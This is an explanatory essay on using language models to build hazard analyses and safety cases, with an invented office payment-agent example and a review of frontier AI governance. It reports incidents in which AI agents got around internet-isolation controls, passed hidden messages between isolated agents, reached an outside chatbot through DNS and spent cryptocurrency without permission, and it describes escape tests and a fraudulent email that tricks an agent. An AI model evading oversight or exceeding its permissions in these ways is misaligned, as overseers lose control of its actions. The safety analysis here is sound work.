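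A defeater can be valuable even when every fact in the safety case is right. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A safety case that cited this figure to show that staff can stop a misbehaving agent quickly would leave out the time before the order. 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes a September incident in which monitoring detected an agent's unauthorized internet connection within 15 minutes. A person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job two and a half hours later. A tree with the branch "reviewers are still deciding whether the alarm is real" would supply the defeater.

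Challenges need to be specific enough to answer, unlike "monitoring could fail." They also take time to answer, and some will be unfounded, since a model that looks for problems tends to report some even in sound work. If the model raises no objection, that adds very little support to the case. Before citing the lack of objections as evidence, the team would have to plant known flaws in copies of the argument and count how many the model catches.

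Using the model's probabilities requires more evidence, because the argument then depends on the model. The team would need to show that the model is well calibrated for this kind of event, given the earlier steps on the path. If simulator sessions can provide that evidence, the case can cite the sessions and leave the model out. For rare failures, there is usually no data to check the model's figure against, so it is useful mainly for testing how sensitive the decision is to the probability. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* treats generated risk scores as candidates for expert review, and warns that a score without recorded assumptions can mislead reviewers.

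Even perfect probabilities leave a gap, because

total risk = risk from the listed paths + risk from the unlisted paths

and the tree covers only the listed ones. Support for the claim that the unlisted part is empty, or small enough to ignore, is the hardest thing to get from a model. A single overlooked hazard can refute the claim, while no number of confirmed hazards can prove it. Siddique argues that nobody can verify completeness before deployment, and the Fraunhofer review sets a more modest goal of improving coverage and making the remaining uncertainty visible.

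"The model found no more" does count for something, and Bayes' theorem shows how much. Let p be the probability that a serious hazard is missing from the list, and d the probability that the model would find it if it were. Assume that reviewers correctly reject any invalid suggestions. If the model finds nothing new, the probability that a hazard is missing becomes

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

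Suppose p is 50%. A search with d at 0.65 lowers it to 26%, but one with d at 0.1 lowers it only to 47%. The lower value of d is probably closer to the truth in most cases, because the experts and the model have already found the easy hazards, and d is the model's chance of finding one that everybody has missed so far. Running the same model again helps even less if it tends to miss that kind of hazard. Capture-recapture can't support the claim either, since it also goes wrong when both searches miss the same things.

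A team can defend the narrower claim that it searched for hazards using stated methods, that the search performed well on tests that could have exposed gaps, and that it has a plan for hazards discovered later.

### An agent with access to email and payments

Suppose an office wants an AI agent to read its email and pay suppliers' invoices of up to $5,000. (The office and its figures are invented.) A first draft of the safety case might contain this:

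- Claim: We have adequately identified the agent's hazards.
- Argument: A capable model searched for hazards until it ran out.
- Evidence: The model listed 60 hazards and, when we asked for more, found no more.

The defeaters are easy to find. The model may have stopped because 60 items is already a long answer, and a new session might produce others. The request described "a payment assistant with a spending limit", which may have kept the model from questioning the limit. If a fraudster gets the agent to change a supplier's bank details, the agent could send ten payments of $4,900 without any of them exceeding the $5,000 limit. Nobody can measure "adequately" either, and the STPA tool by Tetteh and colleagues would flag the word in a safety constraint.

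A better version begins with a claim that someone could show to be wrong:

- Claim: For invoices up to $5,000 and the tools in the attached description, every severe hazard we found has a tested control, and our search passed the incident test below.
- Separate expert work: Two security engineers and an accounts clerk listed hazards before seeing the model's tree. The merged list has 74 valid hazards, of which 31 came from both sides, 29 from the model alone and 14 from the people alone.
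- Incident checks: Of 40 incidents from after the model's training cutoff, 34 followed a path in the tree. We added the six missing paths, then tested the revised tree on 20 other incidents and found a path for each.
- Framing tests: We ran the request with neutral, reassuring and alarming openings. Two severe hazards appeared only with the alarming one, and we added both.
- Stated gaps: We have not analyzed invoices in other languages, or what happens when the agent deals with a supplier's own agent. Until we have, a person approves those payments.

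The model missed 14 hazards that the people found. One might come from the clerk, who knows that criminals sometimes take over a supplier's real mailbox, so a request to change bank details can come from the correct address. If several of the 14 are severe, the team has direct evidence that the model's list alone would not have been enough.

Real incidents can supply paths that an office would be unlikely to think of. In July 2026, models at OpenAI got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to 日本時事新聞, they also wrote files to an internal service for software packages to pass messages between agents that should have been isolated from one another. Agents in the office could use a shared drafts folder the same way. The agent in the September incident reached an outside chatbot through the system that translates internet names into addresses. In another case that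 OpenAI disclosed, an agent spent cryptocurrency without permission when it was meant for testing, which is uncomfortably close to the office's own plans.

The team used new incidents for its second test because the revised tree was bound to match the six incidents they had just added to it. Matching 20 out of 20 is still only modest evidence. If 14% of incidents of this kind followed no path in the tree, the team would still get a perfect score about 5% of the time. To lower that 14% to 1%, the team would need 299 incidents without a miss. Public records also overrepresent incidents that somebody noticed and chose to report.

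This version still can't rule out a hazard that the experts, the model and the incident reports all omit, but it gives the office a way to respond. If a severe incident has no path in the tree, the claim has failed, and the agent should lose its payment access until the team has reviewed the search.

### Records that let someone else check the tree

A reviewer can test the office's argument only if the team has kept the material behind it:

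- the exact model version, the date, and settings such as temperature;
- every prompt in full, including standing instructions;
- the system description, documents and retrieved passages that the model received;
- all runs, because showing only the best of ten hides how much they varied;
- every rejected item, with the reason and the name of the person who rejected it;
- who or what first proposed each hazard: an expert, the model or an incident report.

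The tool by Tetteh and colleagues records much of this automatically. For each run, it writes a manifest with its version, the model, the temperature, the random seed and the full command that started the run. The manifest also contains separate hashes of the system description and the model's instructions. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if even one character of the text changes. A separate log has one line for each call to the model, with the time, the length of the text and hashes of the prompt and the reply.

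By default, the log stores only the hashes, to protect confidential data. A team preparing a safety case can use a hash to verify that a saved prompt is the original, but can't reconstruct the prompt from it, so the team should switch on the option to keep the full text. Rerunning the command isn't a reliable substitute. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that providers don't guarantee the same output for the same seed, and a provider may withdraw the model.

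The tool's eight automatic checks look for problems such as vague wording, standards missing from a reference list, and overconfident terms like "complete" or "certification-ready". If any check reports an error, the tool won't produce a PDF or send an email unless an engineer writes a justification, which goes into the manifest word for word. The engineer can always open the working files to repair the analysis.

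This is a good design for keeping unfinished work away from a regulator, but the checks mostly concern form. "The relief valve fails because its battery is flat" could pass all eight checks even if the valve has no battery. In the tests, DeepSeek V3 returned truncated replies for eight slots, which the tool logged as "not applicable" with a note of what had happened. A reader who only counts the entries would mistake these for judgments that no hazard exists, so a safety case should list unanswered slots separately.

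The manifest doesn't cover rejected items or who found what, so a record of human review needs to cover both. The AS-PHALT tool, described in Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, includes this review in its workflow. An engineer first corrects a description of what the system should do, which keeps mistakes in it from spreading through the hazard list. The model then proposes hazards in a fixed format, and the engineer removes duplicates and irrelevant entries. After this review, the tool suggests ratings for severity, exposure, probability and avoidability and combines them into a safety level. The ratings need the closest attention because models rated hazards badly in the 2026 car benchmark.

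The same group tested its approach on a small case of people and machines working together in a factory. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, a conference abstract, reports that the structured process produced a better list of hazards than an ordinary model and took experts less effort than a workshop. But the list was less complete than the one experts produced alone. This is only one small case, but it supports using such a tool to suggest candidates and is a reason not to cite it as proof that the list is complete.

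### Should regulators qualify the tool or the workflow?

Safety standards already have rules for software tools that engineers use. Under ISO 26262, for example, a car company considers whether an error in the tool could cause a hazard and how likely later steps are to catch the error. The less likely those steps are to catch it, the more evidence the company needs to gather that the tool works, a process called tool qualification.

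Siddique thinks tool qualification is the wrong test for language models because it addresses whether a tool gives correct output and ignores how the output affects the people who read it. He says Annex C of ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 covers the qualification of AI tools but has the same omission. He would instead qualify the workflow: who works first, what they see, how much time they have and who merges the results.

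He is right that a test of the model alone can't show how many hazards its reviewers will overlook. He overstates the contrast a little, since ISO 26262 does consider whether later steps would catch an error. Anyone who applies that rule honestly should be strict with model-generated trees, because missing branches are hard to notice.

Nobody seems to have established a procedure for qualifying a workflow. A reasonable trial would give several teams a system with known hazards, have half of them follow the proposed workflow and half work without a model, and compare the hazards they miss and the invalid ones they accept. This trial would be expensive, and a new model or a shorter schedule could make its result out of date. Cheaper automated tests are still useful for checking things such as whether the tool logs every call and whether the export block works. A company could run those tests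 after every update and repeat the trial only after a major change.

### When a model analyzes itself or a close relative

Tetteh and colleagues had their tool analyze its own design and compared the output with 29 principles. Of these, 21 concern the content of a good analysis, and eight concern the system around the model, such as logging its calls and keeping its version fixed. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 18 of the content principles and all eight system principles. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini together recovered 12 content principles and three system principles.

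Tetteh and colleagues write that the Claude pair recovered the principles from the tool's design alone. But the instructions for that run already contained all 29 principles, so the models may have been repeating them. A second test, on a code-review tool, has the same problem because the instructions mentioned audit logs, although the tool's description didn't. But models can evidently think of many of these hazards unprompted, since the two GPT models averaged 4.7 of the eight over three runs with no principles in the instructions, more than with the full set. Nobody knows whether the Claude models would have found all eight without the principles.

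A more basic limit is that matching a list of known principles can't reveal a hazard missing from the list, and a model's blind spots are likely to be missing. In the office example, the agent and the model that analyzes it come from the same family, so an email that tricks the agent into changing a supplier's bank details might also seem harmless to the analyzing model. The office should use another developer's model as well, though some blind spots are common to the whole industry. It should also send the agent fraudulent emails in a test environment and see what it does.

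OpenAI does something similar on a much larger scale. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environments where it trains new ones. A successful escape reveals a real hole even if the models missed others, but failure is weaker evidence that the environments are secure, because a successor might try something that none of these models tried.

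### Safety cases written by models

Some researchers have had models write the safety case as well. Odu and colleagues studied the component of Baidu Apollo, open-source software for self-driving cars, that predicts where other road users will go. They first wrote a safety case by hand, which produced 16 documents. They then gave a language model those documents and other engineering knowledge and had it recreate the case. They see promise in combining manual and model-generated work.

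The experiment tests whether a model can turn an existing analysis into an argument. It provides little evidence about whether a model can find hazards, because people had already identified them. Odu and colleagues applied a single guide word, "wrongly", to each of the component's five functions, which gave malfunctions such as "wrongly predicts the future position of an obstacle". Their list omits predictions that arrive too late or never arrive, and a model that reproduced this safety case perfectly would omit them too.

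Other tests have been easier still. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) found four works that tested models with quizzes, which included questions like how many elements a goal structure has. The answers are in manuals available online, so a good score may only show that the model was trained on them.

Chen and colleagues' tool handles one part of the problem more rigorously. Models including ChatGPT-4 break a claim into smaller ones and translate them into formal statements, and a separate program checks the logic. In the office example, the tool could confirm that "the agent pays at most $20,000 a day" follows from "each payment is at most $5,000" and "the agent makes at most four payments a day". This check would catch a bad inference that fluent prose can hide, but it wouldn't reveal that the money was going to the wrong account unless somebody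 had put that hazard into the case.

### What frontier AI rules and developers ask for

Researchers have urged AI developers to adopt safety cases for some time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules.

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to write risk scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. These scenarios are paths in the sense used here because they describe how a model could lead to large-scale harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced in May (OpenAI, 2026), sets out how the company's practices align with the code and with a Californian law on frontier AI. It includes the development of risk scenarios and threat models. It covers released models and, in some cases,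 models the company uses internally, where the risk is that they get around human oversight.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behavior. Two months later, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI introduced safety cases along with a review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or hold back the release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees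 these decisions.

Neither the EU code nor OpenAI's documents appear to set conditions for hazard analyses that a language model has written. A developer could apparently use its current model to draft the risk scenarios for the next one, then include them in a safety case without disclosing which ones a person had thought of.
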